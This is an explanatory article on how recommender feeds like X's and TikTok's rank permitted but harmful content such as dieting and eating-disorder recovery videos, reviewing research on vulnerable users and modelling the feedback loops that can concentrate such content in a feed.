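# Recommender systems that feed harmful but permitted content to vulnerable users, and how to detect this before launch

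## How does a feed choose what to show, and what do platform rules cover?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, and in what order. Recommender systems produce TikTok's For You feed, Instagram's Explore page and X's home timeline, and much of what appears there comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. Platforms have rules about what people may post, but a recommender system can harm users without showing them anything that breaks those rules, by repeatedly showing one theme, such as dieting or sadness, to people whom that theme hurts. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) describes how successive recommendations can narrow the range of videos a user sees, and how harm can build up even when each video complies with the platform's rules. The European Commission issued preliminary findings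 against TikTok over this effect in November 2026.

Material that breaks neither the law nor the platform's own rules is usually called permitted content, even if it harms people.

### From thousands of posts to one screen

X publishes the code of its For You feed, which makes the feed easier to describe exactly than most. Other large feeds differ in the details but go through broadly similar stages.

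When a user opens the app, the system looks up their recent activity and the accounts they follow, then gathers posts it might show. As X (2026) explains, some of these posts come from followed accounts. The rest come from a retrieval model, which converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. This leaves a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August 2026 version of the code. Fifty remain after scoring, and thirty-five reach the user.

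A second model then predicts how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it, follow its author, mark it "not interested" or report it, and how many seconds they will look at it. It bases these predictions on what the user has done before. X has removed nearly all the relevance rules that engineers once wrote by hand. None of the fifteen predictions X lists concerns how the user feels afterwards.

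The system combines the predictions into one number with a weighted sum:

**score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)**

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of an action, wᵢ is the weight the company gives it, and Σ adds up the products over all the actions. Welcome actions have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. In August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports the same three figures from Business Insider's separate reading of the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also lists weights of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing and −234 for a report.

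The weights multiply predictions of how likely one viewer is to like or report a post, not counts of other people's likes and reports. The popular belief that one report cancels out 468 likes, which comes from dividing the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5), is therefore wrong. Reports are rare, so the predicted probability of one is tiny, and only a very large weight lets it affect the ranking.

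The feed then adjusts the summed scores, a stage known as re-ranking. X multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. The second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Another step penalises posts that closely resemble each other. After the ranking, a visibility check removes content such as spam and gore.

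Suppose three posts compete for the top of the feed of a user who has lately been watching dieting videos to the end. The example uses invented probabilities and X's weights from August. Each cell shows the predicted probability, followed by how much it adds to the post's score.

| Prediction (weight) | Photo from a band the user follows | Dieting video from a stranger | Political argument from a stranger |
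|---|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| Reply (5) | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.40 |
| Copy link (20) | 0.001 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.20 | 0.005 → 0.10 |
| Seconds of viewing (0.004) | 5 → 0.02 | 90 → 0.36 | 15 → 0.06 |
| Report (−234) | 0.00001 → −0.002 | 0.0001 → −0.023 | 0.001 → −0.234 |
| Sum | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| After the discount for strangers | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

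The dieting video scores highest because of viewing time, although the user is three times as likely to like the photo. Without the viewing-time row, the video would score 0.21 and come last.

X apparently did not always count viewing time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found no sign of it in the code that the company, then called Twitter, released in 2023. It described this absence as a good thing, because people cannot help staring at some posts that they would never like or share.

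### The layers of rules

The score measures expected reactions, and a user may react strongly to something that is bad for them. Platforms deal with harmful material mostly through a separate set of rules, and removal is the most severe action those rules allow.

TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general, describes automated systems that check every upload before it goes live. They scan keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio, remove the clearest violations and pass doubtful cases to human moderators. More than 96% of the content these systems removed in 2024 had not been viewed before removal.

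Age restriction is a milder measure that hides a post from younger users. Under the April 2024 version of its recommendation guidelines, Instagram tries not to show under-16s certain posts that discuss self-harm or eating disorders, even from accounts they follow.

Platforms can also leave a post up but not recommend it. TikTok calls such posts ineligible for the For You feed, and the topics that can make a post ineligible include disordered eating, body image, gambling and unoriginal content. Instagram has a similar rule. It says recommended posts should meet a higher standard because people have not chosen to follow the accounts that posted them. Its guidelines exclude posts that promote weight-loss supplements from recommendations, for example, but allow them to stay on the author's page.

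Demotion is weaker again, because the post can still appear in feeds, but lower down or less often. Social Media Today reports that Facebook demotes some content that breaks no rule but gives users a poor experience. On X, posts that fish for replies may now lose the points for predicted replies, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026 by a user, Mick. Mick could not confirm that the penalty is in force, because the public code lacks one of the switches that control it.

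The last layer concerns repetition. TikTok uses the term "concentrated content" for themes that are acceptable in a single video but may become harmful when a user sees them repeatedly. It uses software it calls dispersion models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on those themes. Isola checked TikTok's 2025 risk assessment for how much repetition is too much and found only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

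### How a dieting video passes every layer

In a hypothetical video, a woman cooks salmon, rice and greens. She mentions that she has lost four kilos in six months by eating at home and walking to work, and that she likes how her clothes fit. She gives no calorie target, sells nothing and shows no "before" picture.

In 2024 TikTok sorted weight-loss content into four categories, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported: allowed, not allowed, restricted to adults, and ineligible for the For You feed. The ban covered what TikTok (2024) defined as extreme dieting or fasting, and the misuse of medication or exercise, where these may create "a significant and immediate" risk to health. The woman's dinner does not fall under this ban. A newer version of the guidelines, which the tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces, also bans promoting risky weight-loss methods and "harmful body comparisons", but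 she does neither.

The 2024 text also restricted videos to adults and kept them out of the For You feed if they showed or promoted diets, medication or exercise for "rapid or drastic" weight loss, or if they marketed weight-loss products. ArcaMax's *TikTok to crack down on content that promotes disordered eating* gives restrictive low-calorie diets as one example. Losing four kilos in six months is slow, and the meal is ordinary, so a 14-year-old may see the video and the system may recommend it. The video contains no bait for replies or clicks that would justify a demotion.

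The only remaining limit is on repetition, which a single video cannot exceed. This limit, called dispersion, could affect this video only if TikTok's software recognised its theme as a listed one and the viewer had already been shown too many similar videos. Even then, the video would break no rule, and the system could show it again later or to someone else.

Platform rules allow the video deliberately. Many people would find it pleasant or useful, and a rule strict enough to prohibit it would also prohibit a lot of ordinary cooking and fitness advice.

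### Single posts and whole sequences

Nearly all of these rules apply to individual posts, but users see posts in a sequence. One harmful but permitted video among two hundred watched in an evening is unremarkable, but sixty would make the user's experience very different. A moderator who checked those sixty one at a time would find nothing to remove, because the rules permit each of them.

Moderators are badly placed to notice when a viewer is being shown many similar videos. TikTok first checks a video before it appears in anyone's feed, so nobody can know then whether it will be a viewer's first dieting video of the day or their fortieth. A surge in views or a complaint can prompt a second review, but moderators again compare the post with the guidelines.

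Ranking has a similar limitation, at least on X. The prediction model scores each candidate independently of the others. X designed it this way so that scores would be consistent and the system could store and reuse them. The model uses the user's history, but only to predict what they will react to next.

Some rules count repetition, but often by author. Instagram tries not to recommend accounts that repeatedly share the kinds of content it avoids recommending, and X marks down an author's second and third posts. Sixty dieting videos from sixty different people would trigger neither rule. X also has a penalty for similar posts that compares the posts themselves, but only among the candidates for one request, so moderate repetition can continue from batch to batch. If every batch of thirty-five posts included five dieting videos, they would make up one post in seven for as long as the user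 kept scrolling. Of the measures described here, only TikTok's dispersion directly targets the sequence of videos a viewer sees.

### How a ranking change reaches users

The system that produces these sequences changes often. Mick traced X's weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between. By then, the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. A ranking change can also be a retrained model, a new source of candidates or a new re-ranking step.

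Small changes can reorder a feed. When two users follow each other, X raises the weight of a likely reply from 5 to 20 for original posts. If the band in the example followed the user back, its photo would score 0.99 instead of 0.39 and rank above the dieting video.

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual path of such a change. It starts with an idea, which may come from the designers' own experience, studies of users, or marketing or legal needs. The team then runs an offline evaluation, testing the new version on stored data or simulated users so that no real user is affected. It might check, for example, how well a new model would have predicted last month's clicks. Teams often try several variants at this stage, and some also show an early version to a small group of people.

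A limited release follows, most often as an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the change and others do not. Because the assignment is random, the team can attribute a difference between the groups to the change if it is larger than chance would produce. Ekstrand and colleagues list clicks, time spent and purchases as typical measures. Some teams also survey users about what they thought of the recommendations.

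The team then decides whether to release the change to everyone, revise it and test again, or drop it. This decision is usually based mainly on averages over everyone in the test. The team can also calculate these figures for a segment, which is a group of users who share a trait such as age, behaviour or survey answers. Users under 18 are a segment, and so are people who watched twenty dieting videos last week. A change can barely affect the average user's feed and still alter one segment's feed considerably.

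After the launch, the team keeps monitoring the same measures. By then there is usually no comparison group, because everyone has the new version. So some teams keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for weeks or months. Without one, the team can only compare this month with last month, when school holidays, news events and other launches will have changed the figures too.

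## How can content that breaks no rule harm some people and not others?

The cooking video in the earlier example might give one viewer an idea for dinner, while another viewer, who is trying to stop weighing herself every morning, might remember only the four kilos. In *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, a paper on detecting videos that promote eating disorders, Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026) note that an exercise post can worsen one person's body image and leave another's unchanged.

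Whether permitted content does harm depends on the post, on the person who sees it, and on how much similar material that person sees.

### The post, the person and the amount

Some permitted posts are more likely to hurt than others. A "before and after" photo is more likely than a soup recipe to make viewers compare themselves with the person shown. Platforms can write rules about such features, as TikTok does when it restricts content about "drastic" weight loss. But many permitted posts have only a weak effect on most viewers, and a ban would remove them for everyone.

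Rules about posts also mostly apply regardless of who is watching. Age limits are the main exception, but a rule that hides a video from children does not protect a 30-year-old recovering from anorexia.

One measure of the amount is exposure share, the fraction of what a user sees that falls under a given theme. If a user sees two hundred videos in an evening, one dieting video is an exposure share of 0.5% and sixty is 30%. Only a limit on repetition can treat these two cases differently, but someone has to choose the limit, and the right one may differ between viewers.

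### Experiments with images of ideal bodies

Much of the experimental research is about body image. Researchers typically show one group pictures of thin or athletic people, show another group something else, and ask both how they feel about their own bodies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* pooled 48 articles with 7,679 participants. "Upward comparison" means measuring yourself against someone who seems better off. People shown someone who seemed better off had a worse body image than the comparison groups, by 0.31 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the exposed group would score below about 62% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if the images had no effect. The effects on self-esteem and mental health were smaller, at 0.21 standard deviations.

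Material that promotes eating disorders seems to do more damage than neutral material. Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, showed 273 young women either pro-anorexia or neutral TikTok videos. Body satisfaction fell in both groups, but it fell more among the women who watched the pro-anorexia videos.

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. *Media Effects of Experimental Presentation of the Ideal Physique* (Hausenblas, Campbell and colleagues, 2014) combined 33 laboratory experiments and found mostly small effects, but moderate increases in depression and body dissatisfaction among people at high risk of an eating disorder. According to its figures, as quoted in *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?*, a paper on a Chinese thinness trend, body dissatisfaction rose by 0.34 standard deviations in at-risk groups and fell by 0.03 in general samples, and the overall effect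 was a negligible 0.03. A sample in which one person in six was at risk would produce about that average, and the images would look harmless to anyone who checked only the average.

The social media meta-analysis found a much larger average effect, perhaps partly because some of its comparison groups saw people who seemed worse off than they were. An earlier meta-analysis, *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction*, found stronger effects in participants under 19 and in those already sensitive about thinness.

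It is less clear which trait makes someone vulnerable. Ladwig, Schönhals and colleagues (2025), in *Upward comparison predicts an increase in state body dissatisfaction after fitspiration exposure*, showed thirty fitness posts from Instagram to 131 women, 60 of whom reported a current eating disorder. Average body dissatisfaction rose from 5.57 to 6.07 on a nine-point scale. Women who habitually compared themselves with more attractive people ended up more dissatisfied than their starting scores predicted, but taking eating-disorder symptoms into account did not improve the prediction.

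Ladwig and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The symptom and dissatisfaction questionnaires overlap, so the starting dissatisfaction score may already have accounted for most of what symptoms could predict. Women with eating disorders may also have become used to fitness images. The study had no comparison group that saw other pictures, so it is weak evidence that fitness posts caused the rise. Still, a platform that protected only people with a diagnosis could miss others who react just as badly.

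### Effects estimated one person at a time

Most experiments compare groups, so they can't show how each individual reacts. Patti Valkenburg and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have instead questioned the same teenagers repeatedly and estimated a separate effect for each one. They check whether a teenager feels better or worse than usual when using social media more.

*The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) looked at passive use, meaning viewing other people's posts and messages without responding. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found very different results.

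| | One-week study (2020) | 100-day study (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63, aged 14–15 | 479, aged 14–18 |
| Questions | Six times a day | Every evening |
| What varied | Whether they had just used social media passively | Minutes spent on their favourite apps |
| Smallest effect counted | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Felt better | 46% | 11% |
| Little or no difference | 44% | 24% |
| Felt worse | 10% | 64% |

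The share who felt worse may not have risen from 10% to 64% in a few years. The later study's threshold for counting an effect was half as high. It also covered TikTok, which the earlier study did not. Time on TikTok had one of the most negative average effects on happiness (−0.09), while time on Snapchat had a slightly positive one (0.03). The earlier study's sample was also small, so its 10% represents only about six teenagers.

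Neither study recorded which posts the teenagers saw. In the 100-day study, they reported their happiness and app use on the same evening, so a bad day may have led to more scrolling instead of the reverse. The effects were also small for most of the 64%, since the average was only −0.08. The studies therefore support the claim that effects vary from person to person more strongly than they support any estimate of how many people a feed harms.

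A person's sensitivity can also change. *Changing or stable?* compared two three-week studies of the same adolescents, conducted six months apart with a Covid lockdown in between. The effects of social media had changed for about half to two-thirds of them. A list of vulnerable users might therefore be badly out of date within six months.

In *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, Irmer and Schmiedek (2026) followed 200 children aged 10 to 14 for two weeks. Depressive symptoms increased more in children whose mood suffered most on days when they felt that others were prettier, happier or more popular. A strong reaction to social media use itself did not predict an increase. The comparisons could come from school as easily as from a phone, so some children may come to the feed with a sensitivity to comparison that has little to do with social media.

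There is less evidence about how the amount of exposure matters. Beyens and colleagues found that more time spent passively on Instagram made little difference to 74% of teenagers, while 17% felt better and 9% felt worse. The social media meta-analysis also describes a study by Midgley and colleagues in which people rated themselves after each post in their own feeds. The small drops added up over a session, and self-esteem and mood were lower by the end. But neither study varied the number of posts on one theme while keeping the rest of the feed the same, so they don't show how many dieting videos are too many.

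### Which groups are at risk?

Angela Guarda, who directs the eating-disorders programme at Johns Hopkins Hospital, estimates that social media plays a role in the disorders of about half her patients (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*). This is one doctor's impression of people already ill enough to need treatment, but it is consistent with the stronger reactions of at-risk participants in the laboratory.

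The best evidence on depression comes from the same 100-day study. In *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025) compared the 81 participants who had clinically significant symptoms with the other 398. The depressed teenagers' average insecurity score after scrolling was 34.7, against 17.0 for the others. Both groups spent similar amounts of time scrolling, so a company that looked only at time spent could hardly tell them apart. The depressed teenagers may have seen gloomier posts or reacted more strongly to the same ones, but the diaries can't separate these explanations.

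Some groups may be vulnerable for reasons other than envy. A betting tip or a cocktail recipe may be enough to trigger an urge in someone trying to stop gambling or drinking. A bereaved person might find videos about loss comforting in the first week but want to avoid them by the second month. Experiments on body image measure neither reaction, so their effect sizes can't be applied to these groups.

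Some of the body-image research includes men, which gives limited evidence about boys. Ladwig and colleagues cite work in which men who were already unhappy with their muscles seemed more likely to feel worse after seeing fitness images. Unlike a picture of an attractive body, advice on changing one's body gives a boy something to do. A video about steroids or extreme "bulking" could damage his health even if it made him feel more confident, and a questionnaire about body satisfaction would record the added confidence as an improvement. Research on TikTok and body image offers little help here, because most of the 58 studies reviewed in *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) used unrepresentative samples of young women.

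### Support from the same content

Posts about illness, bodies and distress also help people. Sylvia Colt-Lacayo, a student who uses a wheelchair, told Wells and colleagues that Instagram used to make her feel she didn't look the way she was supposed to. Then she began following other disabled people, and could see older disabled people on the app simply being happy.

In *Tied In on TikTok*, Bickham, Chu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such support on a larger scale. They used software to classify the emotions in more than 560,000 comments on 43,040 TikTok videos about eating disorders. Pairs of users who exchanged more comments were more positive towards each other, and this pattern was stronger than in a set of videos on other subjects. It was especially clear under recovery videos, where people praised one another for finishing treatment or eating a food they feared. Under videos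 promoting eating disorders, frequent commenters mostly swapped calorie counts and weights, and their tone barely changed.

This is decent evidence that people form supportive relationships around recovery videos, but not that the videos make them healthier. Friendly pairs may keep talking while unfriendly ones stop. Most pairs in the data interacted only once, and viewers who feel worse but never comment are missing from it.

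A post can even help and harm the same person. The social media meta-analysis cites an experiment by Cohen and colleagues (2019) in which "body-positive" posts improved young women's mood and body satisfaction but also made them think of themselves more in terms of their appearance.

### One survey, two headlines

The best-known dispute over who gets hurt concerns research by Instagram's own staff. In September 2021, Wells and colleagues reported in the Wall Street Journal on leaked slides from 2019 and 2020, one of which read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook, Instagram's owner, replied twelve days later. Its head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), argued in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the app more often helped girls who were struggling, and published more of the figures.

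| Girls who reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-image issues | 22% | 45.5% | About a third |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

In the first row, about 325 of every thousand girls with body-image issues said Instagram made those issues worse, which the Journal reported as "one in three". The other 675 said it helped or made no difference, and Facebook stressed this majority. Facebook also pointed out that body image was the only one of twelve issues on which more girls answered "worse" than "better".

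Much of the argument was about denominators. The slide's figure of a third covers only teenage girls who said they had body-image issues, although the wording suggests all teenage girls. The Journal mentioned this, but Raychoudhury complained that it wasn't explicit enough. The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference to the figures on suicide. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook preferred to say that this was about 1% of everyone surveyed. The percentages within the affected group are more useful for protecting vulnerable users, because the 1% mostly reflects how few teenagers reported suicidal thoughts.

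Of every thousand girls, 220 felt better about their bodies and 325 others felt worse. The first group's gain doesn't help the second, so subtracting one number from the other doesn't resolve the question either.

Raychoudhury acknowledged that the survey could not establish what Instagram had caused. Girls gave their own opinions about the whole app, which includes both messages from friends and recommended fitness posts from strangers. A girl could answer "better" because of the messages even while the recommendations were making things worse for her.

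### A recovery video with two viewers

Suppose a young woman films herself eating pizza for the first time in two years. To show how far she has come, she includes a photo of herself at her thinnest and lists what she used to eat in a day. Leila, who is 17 and a year into recovery from anorexia, feels less alone and leaves an encouraging comment. Ruth, also 17, has recently started skipping meals. She saves the photo and copies the list.

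Ruth's reaction is plausible. Kruger and colleagues cite a case study of an adolescent girl whose feed had filled with videos meant to combat anorexia. She said they had inspired her to restrict her food. The reviewers conclude that it is still unclear when recovery content helps and when it harms.

The "recovery" label is a poor guide to what a post contains. One study in the review examined 1,074 captions tagged as binge-eating recovery. About one in six discussed restrictive diets, and a similar proportion discussed monitoring weight or body shape. The posts about monitoring had somewhat more plays and shares than the rest.

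A platform could ask the young woman to cut the photo and the list. This is worth doing because it would probably keep most of what Leila values and remove what Ruth copied. The edit might not be enough, since the girl in the case study reacted badly to videos meant as warnings. Banning the video would deprive Leila of support, and an age limit would treat both girls alike. A cap on repetition might spare Ruth the next forty such videos, but it would also show Leila less of the community she relies on.

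To treat Leila and Ruth differently, the platform would have to know which girl is at greater risk. In 2021, two Facebook researchers told Wells and colleagues that they struggled to identify the users at greatest risk. Viewing data may not help much, because both girls might watch the video to the end and then search for more.

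## Why does a ranking system feed a vulnerability?

A ranking system records that Ruth watched the recovery video to the end and saved it, but not that she skipped meals. It predicts that she will spend a long time on similar videos, and it is probably right. It shows her more of them, she spends a long time on those too, and that becomes data for its next predictions. This feedback loop works even if nobody at the company wants Ruth to be ill and the system can't detect that she is.

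*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a cycle in which what a system shows affects what users do, and what they do becomes training data, which affects what the system shows next. If Ruth saw forty dieting videos this week and one about dogs, the system has plenty of data on how she responds to dieting videos but almost none on whether she would rather watch dogs. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) illustrates the problem with two toy film recommenders. The one that chooses films using its own earlier estimates wrongly infers that two users have the same taste, while the one that chooses at random does not.

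### The loop in numbers

Suppose dieting videos make up 3% of a user's feed, or six in two hundred. She watches dieting videos for 26 seconds on average and other videos for 20. Her relative engagement with the theme, r, is 26 ÷ 20 = 1.3.

Suppose also that the system gives each theme a share of the next feed in proportion to the viewing time it has just earned. The six dieting videos earned 156 seconds and the other 194 earned 3,880, so dieting gets 156 ÷ 4,036, or 3.9%, of the next round. The pattern is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the theme's share divided by everything else's share. Each round multiplies the odds by r:

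**odds after n rounds = starting odds × rⁿ**

A 3% share corresponds to odds of 0.031. Ten rounds at r = 1.3 multiply those odds by 13.8, to 0.43, or a 30% share.

| Relative engagement | Start | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 3% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| r = 1.1 | 3% | 4.7% | 7.4% | 11% | 17% |
| r = 1.3 | 3% | 10% | 30% | 61% | 85% |

In this model, a user who watches each dieting video for six extra seconds ends up with a feed that is mostly about dieting. A user who finds the videos slightly dull gets almost none, even though the system and the starting point are the same. The model holds each user's interest in dieting constant, so only the feed changes over time.

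The model doesn't define the length of a round, which could be one session or the time between two updates of the system, so it can't predict how many days the change would take. It also leaves out satiation, the tendency to tire of a theme. If r fell as the videos piled up, and reached 1 when they made up 20% of the feed, the share would settle there, which is still forty videos in two hundred.

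Many systems also explore, deliberately showing things outside a user's known interests to learn more about the user. If a tenth of the feed always came from the original mix and the loop determined the rest, the share after twenty rounds would be about 77% instead of 85%. Dispersion rules, a limited supply of videos and the other predictions in the score could also slow the growth. But r could rise if the videos make Ruth more preoccupied with food and she watches the next ones for longer.

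### Watching and wanting

People sometimes watch things they don't want to see. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how morbid curiosity draws attention to distressing material, so many people will watch it if an algorithm keeps recommending it. *Impact Ambivalence* (2023) is about people with eating disorders who get trapped in a cycle of watching food content. Facebook's researchers have acknowledged the general problem. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a system amplifies interactions that don't reflect the user's real preferences.

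Ruth might tell a friend that she wishes these videos would go away, then watch four more that night. The system would record her viewing, but her wish could affect the ranking only through another signal, such as the "not interested" button. With X's weights from August 2026, a 1% predicted chance that she would press this button would have outweighed ninety predicted seconds of viewing, but only if the model had learned to predict the press. Someone who is absorbed in the videos, or ashamed of watching them, may never press it.

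KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by experts on recommender systems, recommends designing feeds for long-term value to users. Long-term value is harder to measure than viewing time. Asking people what they want helps, but in a bad week Ruth might ask for more calorie lists.

*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) adds content warnings to data on users' preferences, so that researchers can test whether personalisation leads to more of the labelled material. The warnings cover things that some people prefer to avoid, such as animal deaths, but they can't show whether a particular viewer is one of those people.

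### When recommendations also change the user

The dieting example kept the user's taste fixed. Much of the formal research asks what happens when it moves.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item by a number, μ, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. In their simulations, each click or refusal changes μ slightly. They call interest "degenerate" if μ moves without limit away from its starting value. They prove that this is certain to happen eventually if the system keeps showing the item forever and there is always a chance of μ rising further above some level and falling further below it. Interest could still swing back under these conditions, but if the steps are also limited in size and, at the extremes, push outwards on average, μ ends up moving without limit in one direction for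 good.

A simpler version of the model shows when interest stays within bounds:

**μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b**

Here b is a constant push, and k is how strongly current interest affects the next change. If k is above zero, interest grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed level, as it might for someone who gets bored. The outcome therefore depends on how real people respond to repetition, which a proof can't establish.

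Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user choosing from a hundred items, shown five at a time, over 5,000 rounds. Every system except random selection quickly narrowed to five items. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's interests changed those interests faster than systems that had to learn them. Adding a little random error to the perfect system sped up the change, because it led the system to items that the user became attached to more quickly. Larger errors slowed the change.

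The best remedies were continued random exploration and a steady supply of new items, which lets a system avoid showing the same item endlessly. But a feed can still show a vulnerable user sixty different dieting videos, so protecting that user would require a limit on the theme as a whole.

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that this model treats items as unrelated, although whether a user likes one dieting video helps predict whether they will like the next. Their model scores items by comparing a list of numbers for the user with one for each item, much as X's retrieval model does. They assume that users like high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts, and low-scoring items slightly less. The system updates its predictions after each reaction.

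The user and the system provably keep changing each other unless the system's profile of the user shows no preferences at all. Any initial preference in the profile becomes more pronounced every round. This happens even if the user drifts only slightly, but the proof doesn't establish how fast.

Their simulations suggest that keeping problematic items rare does little to protect users. In one, 1% of 100,000 items were problematic, and the simulated users leaned towards them from the start. The chance of recommending those items kept rising, even when the researchers cut their share to 0.1%. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones served as a "bridge" to them. On a real platform, the bridge might be adjacent content, which is permitted but close in theme to something banned. In a separate test, the preferences of the most easily influenced users changed fastest.

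*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a system can increase engagement by changing its users' preferences. It compares a system trained to maximise immediate engagement with one trained by trial and error to maximise engagement over a longer period. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the feed could easily satisfy. Some preferences also made users more predictable, and therefore easier to engage.

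The table gives three scores for what users chose, based on their preferences at that moment, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| System | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
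| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second system looks best when judged by users' current preferences, but what they chose was worth nothing by their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward the system for shifting users' preferences. Their result shows that this kind of training can produce such shifts, but not how often it does so on real platforms.

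### Later tests and extensions

In some later models, users partly resist the recommender's influence. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), each user's tastes are partly pulled back towards where they began. Under certain conditions, those tastes settle at a stable point instead of continuing to grow. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting.

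Chee and colleagues also found that penalising a recommender system for harm, an obvious safeguard, can fail. The platform they model never recommends harmful items, but users can find them elsewhere. If users' tastes are fixed, the penalty doesn't change the recommendations, because the best way to keep users away from harmful items is to keep them clicking on recommended ones, which the system is already designed to do. If tastes can change, the safest recommendations may differ from those that get the most clicks.

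They tested this with simulated users and real film ratings, counting a film as harmful if its parental guide rated it "Severe" in a category such as violence. For action films, a method that allowed for changing tastes led users to harmful choices 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.1% for one that assumed fixed tastes. The method that allowed for changing tastes also got slightly more clicks. The finding about penalties may not apply to dieting videos, since the platform itself recommends those.

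Recommendations may also change people in ways that increase their engagement. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (2025) describes an earlier one-user model in which recommendations made the user's opinions more extreme, which in turn increased engagement. In the dieting example, r would then rise as the feed fills up.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) tested how TikTok's feed responds to a user's behaviour, which is the system's half of the loop. Its software learned by trial and error which interactions, such as likes, would steer the feed towards a chosen topic and emotional tone. This is good evidence that the feed does respond, but it can't show how a person would react to the content, because no person was watching.

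The evidence for the human side of this process is weaker. In *First, do no harm*, Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) say that standard algorithms often trap suicidal users in echo chambers of harmful content. Their simulation doesn't test this, because it raises a "vulnerability" setting without changing what the simulated users watch. The share of harmful films in the standard recommender's results therefore stays at 9.2% throughout.

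### Recovery videos beside harmful ones

The loop can begin with a video that helped the viewer. Ekstrand and colleagues, drawing on Golbeck's *Recommender System-Induced Eating Disorder Relapse* (2025), warn that recommender systems may associate recovery content with content that promotes eating disorders. The system could then show a person in recovery videos that distress them or contribute to a relapse.

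Videos that promote eating disorders have a lot in common with videos about recovery. In the categories Bickham and colleagues used to sort TikTok videos, content promoting a disorder includes people eating on camera, counting calories and talking about guilt over food, while recovery content includes people eating on camera and talking about their struggles. The main difference is whether the video encourages the illness or helps someone recover from it.

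A system that compares videos by their features can easily rate a recovery video and a harmful one as nearly the same. Suppose it scores videos on food, bodies, talk of eating disorders, and attitude to the illness. The recovery video scores (3, 2, 3, −1) and the harmful one (3, 2, 3, 1). Cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two such lists match, is 1 when their scores are in the same proportions. Here it is 21 ÷ 23, or about 0.91, although the two videos have opposite aims. Without the last feature, it would be 1.

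Hashtags don't reliably separate them either. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4, a language model, to summarise the descriptions of videos with coded tags. Videos tagged "edsheeran", a singer's name that starts with "ed", short for "eating disorder", were mostly about recovery and mental health. Recovery also featured under "ana", a common nickname for anorexia.

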